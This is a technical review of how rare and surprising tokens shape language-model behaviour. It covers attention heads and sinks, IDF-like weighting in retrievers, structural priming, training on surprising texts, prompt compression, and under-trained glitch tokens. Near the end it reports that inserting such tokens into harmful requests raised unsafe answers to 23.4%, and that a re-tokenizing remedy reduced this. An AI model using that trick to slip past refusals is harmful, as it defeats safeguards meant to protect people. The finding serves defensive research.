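### How a vector reveals a token's frequency

An attention head can favour rare tokens only if their vectors differ from those of common tokens, and in the lower layers they do. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the vectors at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Common tokens lay near the centre and rare tokens near the edge. The correlation between frequency and distance was strong in the lower layers and weakened toward the top, eventually disappearing in XLNet.

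Li and colleagues call this distance surprisal, but it is not the surprisal of a word in its context. In the lower layers, it mostly reflects how common the token is. Heads in those layers therefore have access to information about token frequency, which is consistent with rare-word heads being found there.

The vectors of rare and common tokens differ partly in length. In GPT-2, Kamoda and colleagues found a correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of the numbers in its initial vector, so rare tokens tend to have longer vectors. But GPT-2 rescales every vector to practically the same length before it reaches a head, so a head can give rare tokens higher attention scores only through the direction of their vectors.

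Kamoda and colleagues found a mechanism that does this. In GPT-2, every query also includes a fixed bias $b$. The score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is therefore a sum of two terms, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i) \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

The second term does not depend on token $i$, so it gives token $j$ the same advantage or disadvantage whichever token attends to it. The contribution of token identity to this term had a rank correlation with token frequency of −0.68 in one first-layer head and −0.31 in another, so both heads are biased toward rare tokens independently of any comparison of content.

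The head with the stronger bias was also the best at linking the pieces of split words and names, such as "sap" and "iens" in "sapiens". Its bias toward rare tokens may help it combine those pieces. If so, the bias would affect how the model processes a rare word more than how much the word steers the answer.

The mechanism cannot work in exactly this way in newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which have no such bias. It could still arise indirectly if all token vectors share a component, because multiplying that component by $W_Q$ adds the same amount to every query, as a bias would.

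### Large weights that contribute little

How much a head copies from a token depends on the token's value vector as well as its attention weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of both in BERT. A head that gave token $j$ its full weight would copy the vector $f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$. With an attention weight of $a_{ij}$, it copies $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, and they used the length of this vector as the token's contribution. In one head in the second layer, the length of $f(x_j)$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. A token at the top of that range with a weight of 0.1 would contribute more (1.27) than a token at the bottom with a weight of 0.9 (0.86).

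Kobayashi and colleagues averaged each word's attention weights and value lengths over all heads and compared the averages with the word's frequency rank in BERT's training data. Rarity had a rank correlation of 0.06 with attention weight, which is practically zero, and 0.75 with value length. Rare words therefore contributed more than common ones mainly because the heads copied more from them per unit of attention.

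However, excluding special tokens and punctuation reveals a weak preference for rare tokens in the attention weights. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was then 0.28, compared with 0.69 between rarity and value length. Averaging over heads could also hide a single head that strongly favoured rare words.

The tokens that had hidden this preference get large attention weights but contribute little. Many of BERT's heads put much of their attention on commas, full stops and the separator between two passages, which are among the most frequent tokens in its training data. The value vectors of these tokens are short, and heads that give the separator more weight tend to copy less from it per unit of weight (a rank correlation of −0.69). Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the attention on the separator had little effect on BERT's predictions.

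Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere. In GPT-2 the sink is often the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Kamoda and colleagues trace this to the unusually high variance of the vector for the first position, which combines with the rescaling step to give that position a high score. They cite earlier work that found the first token's value vector in a medium-sized GPT-2 was 19.4 times shorter than the average.

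A sink can make a rare token look less important than it is. In the earlier example, a token with a lead of 5 got 13% of the attention among 1,000 tokens. If one of the others becomes a sink with a lead of 8, the rare token's share falls to 3.6%. But if the sink contributes almost nothing to the head's output, the rare token still accounts for about 13% of what the head copies, although the head copies about 28% as much in total as before.

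Sinks also show that a model can use frequency to direct attention toward common tokens. A few entries in BERT's vectors are unusually large, and *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links them to how often tokens occur in the training data. Their size is also related to how much attention a token gets from most of the others, a pattern earlier work had found for very frequent special tokens.

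### When rare words matter to the task

The standard measure behind search engines' preference for rare words is inverse document frequency:

$$\text{IDF}(t) = \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number that contain the word $t$. In a million documents, a word found in half of them has an IDF of 0.7 and a word found in 100 has an IDF of 9.2, using natural logarithms. BM25, a classic ranking formula, adds up a document's matches with the query and weights each matching word by its IDF.

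Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, found something similar in a small transformer trained to rank search results. The model takes a query and a document together and returns a relevance score. The strongest component of its table of token vectors correlated with IDF at −0.71. Near the end of the network, four heads collected information about the query words for the final score. In three of them, attention to a query word correlated with its IDF at between 0.78 and 0.88. The fourth mainly attended to the more common words.

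They then tested whether the model uses this component. For a query such as "computer science department number", they made one document that repeated "computer" and another that repeated "science". Changing the component for "computer" to make the word look rarer to the model generally raised the score of the document that repeated it. Making the word look more common lowered that score. Larger changes mostly had larger effects, with some reversals.

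This is unusually good evidence about cause, because the experiment changed a part of the word's vector associated with rarity while keeping the word the same. However, the correlation is −0.71, so that part could also encode something besides rarity. The documents were also very artificial, and the model produced a relevance score rather than a continuation of text. Training a model to rank documents is likely to teach it to favour rare query words, since most documents that mention "digoxin" have something to do with the drug.

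Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026) got a different result in *SmallReason-ColBERT*, where they trained a small retriever for a different kind of search, with long questions that require reasoning. The retriever scores a document by finding the best match for each query token among the document's tokens and adding up the match scores. They added a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much each query token counts. The gate's rank correlation with IDF was −0.02, so it did not systematically favour rare tokens.

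In a question about Hadley cells in Jupiter's atmosphere, the gate gave "What" and "to" a value of 1.00, while "Hadley" got 0.49 and "Jupiter" 0.52. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the gate amplifies words that mark what is being asked for. Their examples don't fully fit this conclusion, since the content word "map" was one of only three tokens above 0.90 in the five queries they inspected.

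They also compared the learned gate with fixed weights based on IDF. On BRIGHT, a collection of difficult search questions, the retriever scored 19.61 without weights, 20.06 with IDF weights and 21.41 with the learned gate, on a measure that rewards ranking relevant documents near the top. Favouring rare words helped a little, but less than the learned gate, whose weights were unrelated to rarity.

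This result shows that a model can learn which tokens matter without giving rare ones more weight, at least when the task rewards something else. However, the gate is not an attention weight, and it works on vectors that may already reflect rarity. It also slightly reduced performance on more conventional searches, from 60.93 to 60.00. The result therefore does not show that rarity is useless for search.

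### Raising attention on purpose

Researchers can also change attention directly, by adding a constant to the scores of chosen tokens before softmax. If a phrase has a total weight of $w$, adding $c$ to the score of each of its tokens changes the total to

$$w' = \frac{w e^{c}}{w e^{c} + 1 - w}$$

Adding 3 to a phrase's attention scores would raise its share of a head's attention from 2% to 29%. The formula doesn't depend on word frequency, so it works equally well for "doctor" and "physician". If the output then follows the phrase more closely, the experiment shows that attention can steer the output, but not that rare words attract more attention without the intervention.

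More attention does not always mean more influence, either. Adding weight to a sink changes little, because the head has almost nothing to copy from it. Adding weight to an informative token should change more, but it takes weight away from the rest of the prompt. Abdallah and colleagues found a similar drawback in a retriever, where the learned gate controls how much tokens count. When they set every gate value below 0.95 to zero, so that only a few tokens counted, the score on ten of BRIGHT's twelve parts fell from 20.16 to 16.02, which shows that the tokens with moderate weights had been contributing a good deal.

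Interventions can also show what a particular head responds to. In Llama-3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues found a head in which "pumpkin" attends strongly to "Halloween". Removing one matched pair of query and key directions weakened that attention. The directions concerned holidays and seasonal events, so this head depended on the words' meaning. A word like "Halloween" may well be rarer than its neighbours in a prompt, so someone who looked only at frequency could mistake such a head for one that favours rare words.

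To test whether rarity changes the output through attention, researchers could replace "doctor" with "physician" in many prompts and record the attention weights and the output. They could then rerun the "physician" prompts while holding the weights at the values they had with "doctor". If the difference in output disappeared, the change in attention would be responsible. If it remained, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps the values that the heads copy, which Kobayashi and colleagues found to be more strongly linked with rarity in BERT.

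## Whether surprise itself increases influence

The same word can be expected in one prompt and unexpected in another. "Electrician" is easy to predict after a description of a woman's day working with fuses and cables, and much harder to predict after one of her day working with pans and ovens. If surprise itself increases influence, the word should change a model's later predictions more in the second prompt, even though its corpus frequency is the same.

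This hypothesis comes from an analogy with human memory. *You had me at hello* (2012) describes the isolation effect, or von Restorff effect, in which people better remember the one item in a list that differs from the others when the rest are similar.

Unlike a person memorising a list, a transformer can still access the earlier tokens in its prompt directly through its attention heads. A surprising word has a higher upper limit on how much it can raise the probability of later words, but its actual effect may be far below that limit.

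To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would have to keep the word the same and change only how expected it is. Let $c$ be the opening description, $x$ the word "electrician", and $x_0$ a word such as "parent" that is about equally likely after either description. Let $q$ be a question to which the woman's job is irrelevant, such as what a man in another town does for a living. If $\ell(y)$ is the log-odds of an answer $y$, the influence of "electrician" is

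$$E(c) = \ell(y \mid c, x, q) - \ell(y \mid c, x_0, q)$$

and the hypothesis predicts a larger value after the kitchen than after the cables. Subtracting the version with "parent" removes the effect of the opening itself. The question has to be irrelevant because "electrician" adds more information to a description of a kitchen than to one of cables, so a larger change in a relevant answer might only be good prediction. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison, and the closest evidence comes from studies with other aims.

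### Unexpected sentence structures

English can describe a gift with a double-object structure ("The girl gave the boy the ball") or a prepositional one ("The girl gave the ball to the boy"). After encountering either structure, people are more likely to use it again, which psycholinguists call structural priming. The sentence they encounter is the prime, and the one they produce later is the target. Priming tends to be stronger when the prime is unusual, for example when its verb normally goes with the other structure. This is called the inverse frequency effect, though it concerns expectation as much as corpus frequency.

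Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, looked for the effect in eight models: GPT-2 large and seven models with about seven billion parameters, including versions of Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral. For a target $T_X$ with structure $X$, they compared its probability after a prime $P_X$ with the same structure and after a prime $P_Y$ with the other one:

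$$\text{PE}(X) = \log p(T_X \mid P_X) - \log p(T_X \mid P_Y)$$

To explain the size of this priming effect, they counted only the tokens from the second noun onward. The two versions of a target are identical before that noun ("The baker gave the"), so any gain one version gets from a prime is an equal loss for the other, and those words can't show whether a matching structure helps.

They then fitted a regression to 30,000 items. In half of them, the prime and the target had no words in common, not even "the", and in the other half they shared words or had words with related meanings. These are some of the coefficients:

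| Factor | Prepositional target | Double-object target |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the prime with the same structure | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Surprisal of the prime with the other structure | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Prime verb's preference for the prepositional structure | −0.13 | 0.23 |
| Shared verb | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Shared determiners, such as "the" | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| Shared preposition | 1.03 | 0.24 |

Priming was stronger when the prime with the matching structure was more surprising. One standard deviation of extra surprisal multiplied the ratio of the target's two probabilities by about 1.5. Verbs also showed the inverse frequency effect. Those that favour the prepositional structure primed the double-object structure more strongly, and vice versa.

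Shared words predicted priming better than surprisal did. A shared verb multiplied the ratio by about 4.5, but this figure is not quite comparable with the one for surprisal. The paper describes all factors as scaled to the same variance, but coefficients above 1 for several factors would then imply more variation than the measurements contain, so the coefficients for shared words probably compare items that share a word with items that do not. The z-scores, which divide each coefficient by its standard error, avoid this problem and were also higher for shared words. For the two kinds of target, they were 38 and 57 for shared determiners, compared with 17 and 15 for the surprisal of the matching prime. In people, repeating function words such as "to" has little effect on this kind of priming, so some of what looks like grammatical priming in the models is closer to word repetition.

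The negative coefficients are a problem for the hypothesis because they mean the measured effect shrank when the prime with the other structure was more surprising. The hypothesis predicts that such a prime would push the model further toward its own structure, making the target less likely and the measured effect larger. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the two primes contain much the same words, so their surprisals tend to rise and fall together and the regression mostly reflects the difference between them. If odd nouns make both versions one standard deviation more surprising, the coefficients nearly cancel, leaving a gain of only 0.13 for prepositional targets and 0.08 for double-object ones. Surprise seems to matter when a structure is unexpected for its words, while general oddness adds little.

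All the factors together explained 26% of the variance for prepositional targets and 23% for double-object targets. The fitting procedure failed to converge in both cases, so the exact coefficients are provisional.

### Learning from error, or learning from people?

One explanation for the inverse frequency effect in people is that they learn from their errors. A less expected sentence produces a larger error, which leads to a larger adjustment. *Is In-context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) found the effect in language models too, and concluded that in-context learning can be viewed as a form of error-driven learning.

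But a model could show the effect without such an adjustment. Jumelet and colleagues point out that if people adapt more after surprising sentences, the text they write will contain this pattern, and a model trained on that text can learn it. A double-object sentence with an unusual verb would then be good evidence that another double-object sentence will follow, just as one mention of "Noriega" was good evidence that a second would follow. Neither study controlled the models' training data, so neither can distinguish between these explanations.

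In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error inside three Llama models. They gave a model several primes with the same verb and structure, and recorded its vector at the verb of the next sentence, where it has to favour one structure or the other. They averaged ten of these vectors and added the result to the model's vector at the verb of a new sentence with no primes before it. Vectors from layer 15 onward reproduced ordinary priming for all 22 verbs in Llama-2-13B.

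They did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. A verb with a strong preference for the prepositional structure gave a vector that pushed new sentences further toward that structure, when the effect predicts a smaller push. Yet the vectors did contain information about the error. If $b$ is a verb's preference for the prepositional structure, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s$ is 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double-object one, the researchers define the error as

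$$e = b - s$$

For a verb with a preference of 0.9 for the prepositional structure, a prepositional prime gives an error of −0.1 and a double-object prime gives 0.9. The error therefore depends heavily on which structure the prime had. When the researchers edited the vectors to change the error, the model's preference shifted as an error-driven account predicts, but such an edit also partly changes the structure. A model may therefore represent how unexpected a structure was without using that information to determine how strongly the structure primes, at least when only one added vector reaches the new sentence. The researchers took vectors only at the verb, before the rest of the sentence had revealed its structure, and they acknowledge that the relevant signal may arise later.

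### Training on a surprising text

Surprise has a much clearer effect when a model is trained on a text than when the text is in its prompt. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) compared training and prompting with the same material in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*.

They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts ranged from true facts to fantastical stories and strings of words in random order. One text about hurricanes, for example, ended by naming vermilion as the colour of joy. Because the text before each keyword changed, the keyword's surprisal could vary while its corpus frequency stayed the same.

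The researchers trained a model on one text at a time. They inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight training examples, and then tested the model on unrelated prompts about the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". After training on the text about joy, one continuation described polluted water as often muddy brown but sometimes vermilion. For a keyword $k$ and $n$ test prompts $t_j$, the score for this spread is

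$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{after}}(k \mid t_j)}{p_{\text{before}}(k \mid t_j)}$$

The keyword's probability in its text predicted the score more consistently than the other seven measurements made before training, which included the text's length and reading difficulty. Keywords spread to the test prompts mainly when their probability was below about 0.001. This pattern appeared in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. In one PaLM-2 model, it appeared after only three presentations of a text, even when they were 20 training steps apart. Keywords spread much less to test prompts on a different theme, such as prompts about jobs after a text about a colour.

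The score is an average of ratios, so it can be high even if the keyword is still improbable after training. But the denominators cannot explain why some texts spread "vermilion" more than others, because all 110 texts for a keyword had the same test prompts and starting model, and therefore the same denominators. Sun and colleagues also sampled continuations from the model and found that the keyword appeared more often when the score was higher.

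### Making the keyword less surprising

The correlation alone could come from the strangeness of the stories rather than the surprisal of the keyword. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues took the four texts with the strongest spread for each keyword, 48 in all, and had Gemini reword them so that related words came before the keyword. One text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion. The reworded version first called them a bright red-orange and then gave vermilion as the more accurate name. This claim was just as false, but the keyword was easier to predict.

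Rewording cut the score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma-2B and Llama-7B, and the models still learned the texts. Some of this drop may be regression toward the mean, since the researchers had picked the texts with the highest scores. But in PaLM-2, ordinary rewriting and spelling out the consequences of the claim both lowered the score less. This is good evidence that the keyword's surprisal matters in training, though the added words may also have helped by giving the model something other than "vermilion" to associate with bananas.

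Training gives an obvious role to surprise, because the loss for a token $x$ is its surprisal. The slope of that loss with respect to the token's own logit $z_x$ is

$$\frac{\partial\left(-\log p(x)\right)}{\partial z_x} = p(x) - 1$$

A training step therefore pushes the token's logit up with a strength of 0.1 if the token already had a probability of 0.9, and 0.9 if it had a probability of 0.1. But the push hardly grows at lower probabilities, reaching 0.999 at 0.001, so a single step does not explain why the spread began around a probability of 0.001. The total increase in log-odds may matter more. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.9 takes an increase of 13.7, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 4.4.

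Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea by following the first five training steps. If the distance explains the spread, a keyword's probability should rise in the test prompts as the model learns it in the original text. The probabilities in both texts rose together in PaLM-2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and the researchers say the mechanism remains unknown.

### The same texts in a prompt

Sun and colleagues then put each of the 1,320 texts into a prompt, with no training, and followed it with the same test prompts. The relation between the keyword's surprisal and its spread was much weaker, though still visible for some keywords, such as "electrician".

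This comes closest to a direct test of the hypothesis, and it provides little support for it. The keywords and texts were the same as in training, and the surprisal of each keyword varied widely across its texts. If surprise strongly increased influence in a prompt, the relation between surprisal and influence should have been easy to see.

This test is not decisive, however. Sun and colleagues ran it only on the smallest PaLM-2 model. Their prompt presented every text as a very strange but true story with numerous strange consequences. This may have encouraged the model to reuse the keyword regardless of the text, hiding some of the differences between texts. Contextual entrainment would also raise the keyword's probability in every case, because every text contained the keyword. The prompt also included each text only once, whereas the main experiments trained the model on each text at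 least 20 times.

False statements in prompts, such as the one that put Japan in Africa, had a stronger effect, but this result is equally hard to interpret because falsity and surprisal changed together.

A plausible reason for the contrast between training and prompting is that only training has a built-in step that compares each prediction with the actual next token. The training algorithm changes the weights according to the error, whereas the weights stay fixed when a trained model processes a prompt. A model could still learn to approximate the comparison. The vector at one token carries information about what is likely to come next, and an attention head at the following token can read that vector and compare it with the actual token. Whether models make much use of this is an open question.

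Titans, an architecture that Google researchers introduced around the start of 2025, has a memory module whose weights change while the model processes a text. Surprising input, meaning input that the memory predicts badly, produces a larger gradient and so changes the memory more. The researchers designed Titans to work this way, so it isn't evidence that ordinary transformers follow a similar rule.

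### Deleting the predictable tokens

If surprising tokens have most of the influence on a model's output, a prompt should work almost as well without its predictable ones. Engineers have tried removing predictable tokens because shorter prompts cost less to process. For example, "The patient was taken to the hospital with acute pancreatitis" might become "patient taken hospital acute pancreatitis", which most readers can still follow.

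Selective Context, a method from 2023, uses GPT-2 to compute the surprisal of each phrase and removes the least surprising ones. According to *Compression Method Matters* (2026), it cut prompts for summaries, questions and conversations by 50%, while the output's BERTScore, the similarity measure also used for semantic leakage, fell by only 0.023 and a measure of faithfulness fell by 0.038.

LLMLingua, also from 2023, first decides how much to remove from each part of the prompt, treating the instruction, the worked examples and the question differently. It then removes predictable tokens segment by segment, using probabilities from a smaller language model. *CompactPrompt* (2025) reports that LLMLingua can compress prompts by up to 20 times with minimal loss, which would reduce a prompt of 2,000 tokens to 100. This compression does not come from surprisal alone, because LLMLingua also protects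 some parts of the prompt.

The next version, LLMLingua-2 (2024), stopped using surprisal to decide which tokens to keep. *Compression Method Matters* reports that this change rests on two objections. The usual language models compute a token's probability only from the text before it, so the probability can miss a reason to keep the token that appears in later text. More fundamentally, a token's predictability is not a measure of how much the task needs it. In "Do not exceed the stated dose", the word "not" is easy to predict on a medicine label, but deleting it reverses the instruction.

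LLMLingua-2 instead trains a separate model to decide which tokens to keep. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) identifies this model as XLM-RoBERTa-large, which reads text in both directions, and reports that it was trained on labels derived from GPT-4's output. LLMLingua-2 compressed prompts three to six times faster than LLMLingua and, according to *Compression Method Matters*, with better quality. LongLLMLingua, a variant for long prompts, also moved away from plain surprisal, by measuring how much the question changes a token's predictability.

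*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), a later comparison of six methods, gives a less favourable picture of compression in general. It used 13 datasets, according to *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026). With short contexts, all the methods did worse as they removed more. The LLMLingua methods, all but one of which use surprisal, had an advantage at higher compression. Answer length hardly changed. On 1,000 questions, Selective Context, LLMLingua and LLMLingua-2 each changed the average by at most 3.1 words for each of three models, though an answer of the same length can still be wrong.

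These results show that models can often do without predictable tokens. They are weaker evidence that surprise itself gives a token more influence. The text before a predictable token already implies it, so the remaining text may supply the same information after the token is deleted, as when a prompt states a fact twice and one copy is removed.

A fair test would delete equal numbers of predictable, surprising and randomly chosen tokens from the same prompts and compare how much the output suffers. Even then, it would be hard to rule out rarity as the cause. Surprisal in small models follows word frequency fairly closely, as the figures for Pythia showed, so a method that uses GPT-2 to remove predictable words will also tend to remove common ones such as "the" and "of". Replacing a deleted word with an equally predictable one of different meaning would at least show whether the model had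 been using the original word.

### Important words and surprising words

People sometimes treat surprisal as a measure of how important a word is to a text. *Expect the Unexpected?* (Lin and Zeldes, 2026) compared surprisal with importance for about 70,000 mentions of people, things and ideas in 255 English documents, from academic articles to courtroom transcripts. Each document had five summaries, and the importance score, from 0 to 5, was the number of summaries in which the person, thing or idea appeared. The researchers computed surprisal with DistilGPT-2, a very small model, and repeated the work with GPT-2 small.

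Importance and surprisal were almost unrelated. Entities that appeared in at least one summary had slightly higher surprisal than the rest, by about 0.1 standard deviations, but the difference did not grow steadily with the importance score. When Lin and Zeldes controlled for a mention's position, its length and whether it contained another mention, the relation reversed, and surprisal was 0.047 lower for each extra point of importance. They describe important entities as more surprising even with these controls, which does not fit that coefficient. Either way, the relation is too small for surprisal to substitute for importance.

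Importance did predict how much a word helped the model with the rest of the document. Lin and Zeldes put each entity's first full mention, followed by a colon, before every sentence of the document in turn and measured the sentences' average surprisal. In an article about discrimination, for example, they compared "Discrimination:" with "Psychologists:" before the same sentence. For entities that scored 0 for importance, the average was 0.02 standard deviations above the document's baseline, while for those that scored 5 it was 0.35 below. When they used only the main noun of each mention, so that longer phrases had no advantage, the figures were 0.04 above and 0.47 below.

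The words that most improved prediction were therefore the ones the document was about, and they were hardly more surprising than others in the original text. This counts against a simple rule that more surprising words have more influence, but the experiment did not compare each added word's effect with its own surprisal. It also measured only helpful influence, so a word that strongly steered the model toward the wrong continuation would have scored badly because it raised the surprisal of the sentences.

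Repetition may also account for some of the benefit. An entity that appears in every summary probably occurs many times in the document, so "Discrimination:" often comes before a sentence that contains "discrimination". Copying alone would make that sentence easier to predict. The differences between kinds of text fit either explanation. Important entities helped most in academic writing, fiction and biographies, which tend to stay with one subject and repeat its name. They made no clear difference in conversations, and in Reddit threads the less important entities helped slightly more.

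## When a token is too rare to be used well

A rare word can steer an output sensibly only if the model has learned something about it. "Digoxin" makes "heart" more likely because the drug appeared in the training text often enough for the model to connect the two. Some tokens are so rare in the training text that the model learns almost nothing about them. Its response to such a token may be weak, or strong but unrelated to the token's meaning. Common tokens can cause similar problems when a prompt splits a word in a way that never occurred in training.

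### How training can miss a token

Developers choose a model's vocabulary before they train it, and they may use different text for each step. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If someone posts on a forum hundreds of thousands of times, their username can become a token. If the developers then leave that forum out of the training text, the token stays in the vocabulary but rarely or never appears in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes the poor use of rare tokens to this mismatch between the two sets of text.

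Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", which the tokenizer forms as a step in building "Infrastructure". The fragment remains a token, although text almost never contains it outside the longer word, which has its own token.

A model stores an initial vector $e_u$ for every token $u$. Training can adjust that vector only through the places where the token occurs:

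$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_u} = \sum_{i\,:\,t_i = u} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_i$ is the initial vector at that position. If the token never occurs, the sum is empty and the vector keeps its random starting values. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay strength $\lambda$, an otherwise untouched vector after $T$ steps is

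$$e_u^{(T)} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\, e_u^{(0)}$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00003, about 5% of the vector's original length remains after 100,000 steps. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes both vectors that stay where they started and vectors that decay toward zero.

At every position, training lowers the logits of all the tokens that did not come next. The model therefore learns not to output a token that never appears in the training data, even though it never learns how to use that token as input. This makes copying the token difficult, because a copying head has to turn the token's vector into a higher logit for the same token, and it was never trained to do this for a token it never encountered.

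Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vectors to read tokens and to score them as outputs. In these models, training does change the vector of a token that never appears in the training data, but the change only makes the token less likely as an output and gives it no useful meaning.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

Two researchers came across this problem in early 2023 while clustering the token vectors of GPT models. When they looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, the same strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, these tokens were among the closest to the average of all token vectors. In GPT-2 XL they tended to be among the farthest from it, perhaps because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output.

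When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan" it wrote "182". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Some replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you", while others were insults or spelled out a different word. One reply was "You are a banana". A few replies changed from run to run even at temperature 0. The researchers guessed that several tokens had almost equal logits and that tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

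A further round of tests with ChatGPT left 374 problematic tokens, 241 of which the researchers judged "merely confused". These were often fragments of familiar words. ChatGPT turned "ignty" into "sovereignty" and "ysics" into "physics", so it had evidently learned which words the fragments came from. The other 133 produced the stalling, invention and abuse. ChatGPT seemed to have been fixed by mid-February 2023, but GPT-3 still gave strange replies.

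Many of the strings looked like usernames or scraps from online shops and game logs, which fits the idea that the developers had filtered the sources of these strings out of the training text. OpenAI had not published that text, so the researchers could not check this directly.

These tokens were very influential by the definition used here, because replacing " SolidGoldMagikarp" with an ordinary word would have changed ChatGPT's reply completely. But the reply had no connection with the token, so a large effect on the output does not show that a model has understood a rare token or used it well.

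### Looking for the tokens in newer models

Land and Bartolo turned the search into a two-step method. They first use the model's weights to draw up a shortlist, for example by looking for tokens whose vectors resemble those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompt the model to repeat each candidate. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. The three models share most of their vocabulary, so whether a token is under-trained depends on the model's training as well as on the tokenizer.

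Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models, some of them from 2026. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The repetition test is the closest to the one from 2023, and these are its results for five of the models:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Not repeated correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 9.1% |
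| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6.8% |

Most of these tokens probably were trained. The test requires an exact match, so a model fails if it completes a fragment into a familiar word, as ChatGPT would have with "ysics". The two Llama models share a vocabulary, yet the larger one failed on 1,684 fewer tokens, which suggests that general ability also affects the count. These counts therefore can't be compared with those from Land and Bartolo's stricter method, but they show that newer models still have trouble repeating thousands of their tokens.

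A token can also be partly learned. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". It answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model had learned roughly what the token means but could not reproduce it. Finke also asked GPT-5 to translate Chinese tokens that mostly came from gambling and adult websites, four times each. Of the 49 tokens he lists, it got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the strings can be understood.

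The Chinese tokens had unusually long vectors, though weight decay should have made the vectors of unused tokens short. A reply to Finke's post warns that many factors affect a vector's length, so length alone is weak evidence of how often a token occurred in training. A strange-looking token may have occurred very often. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* finds groups of ethically troubling tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and their vectors suggest that they occurred too often in the training text.

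### The same text in better-known tokens

The string "fortawesome" is a single token in one of the vocabularies that Tang and colleagues studied. When it appears in a question, the model describes a game about building forts. If the question has "fort awesome", with a space, the model correctly describes a library of icons.

Tang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the text the same but represent it with different tokens. For each problematic token, they search for a sequence of other tokens that the model handles well and that spells exactly the same string. They keep the sequence if it passes a series of tests. This method fixed an average of 82% of the tokens that the models had failed to repeat.

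The replacement is also close to the comparison that studies of rarity need, because it keeps the segment's wording, meaning and position the same and changes only its length in tokens. Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after the string, which were identical in both versions. The loss on those tokens was 3.8% lower on average with the replacement, so the models got more useful information from several familiar tokens than from one they had learned badly.

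The opposite happened with tokens that the models had learned well. In an earlier experiment, the researchers deleted the merge rules that create problematic tokens, which also stopped the tokenizer from building some normal ones. "Infrastructure", for example, split into three pieces, and Qwen3.8-27B began to fail the tests on it. Across the vocabulary, 6.5% of previously normal tokens now failed. This supports a distinction between rare tokens and badly learned ones. A model may have learned a rare token, such as a drug name, well enough to use everything it implies, but it can make little use of a nearly untrained token, whatever the string means to a reader.

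A badly learned token can have a large effect on whether a model refuses a request, even if it hardly affects how the model reads the words beside it. When a question was about a normal token next to a problematic one, replacing the problematic token changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But when Tang and colleagues inserted problematic tokens into 1,000 harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. Replacing those tokens reduced the rate to 6.1%.

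### Prompts that stop in the middle of a token

A prompt can mislead a model even if every token in it is common. Suppose a prompt ends with "natural language processin". Almost any reader would add a "g". Llama-3.2-1B gives "g" a probability of only 0.002, according to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*

The tokenizer splits the unfinished word "processin" into "process" and "in". In the training text, "processing" was always a single token, so the model never saw "process" and "in" followed by "g". Based on that text, the two tokens are good evidence that the word is *not* "processing". This prediction is accurate for the token sequences in the training text but wrong for the text the user typed.

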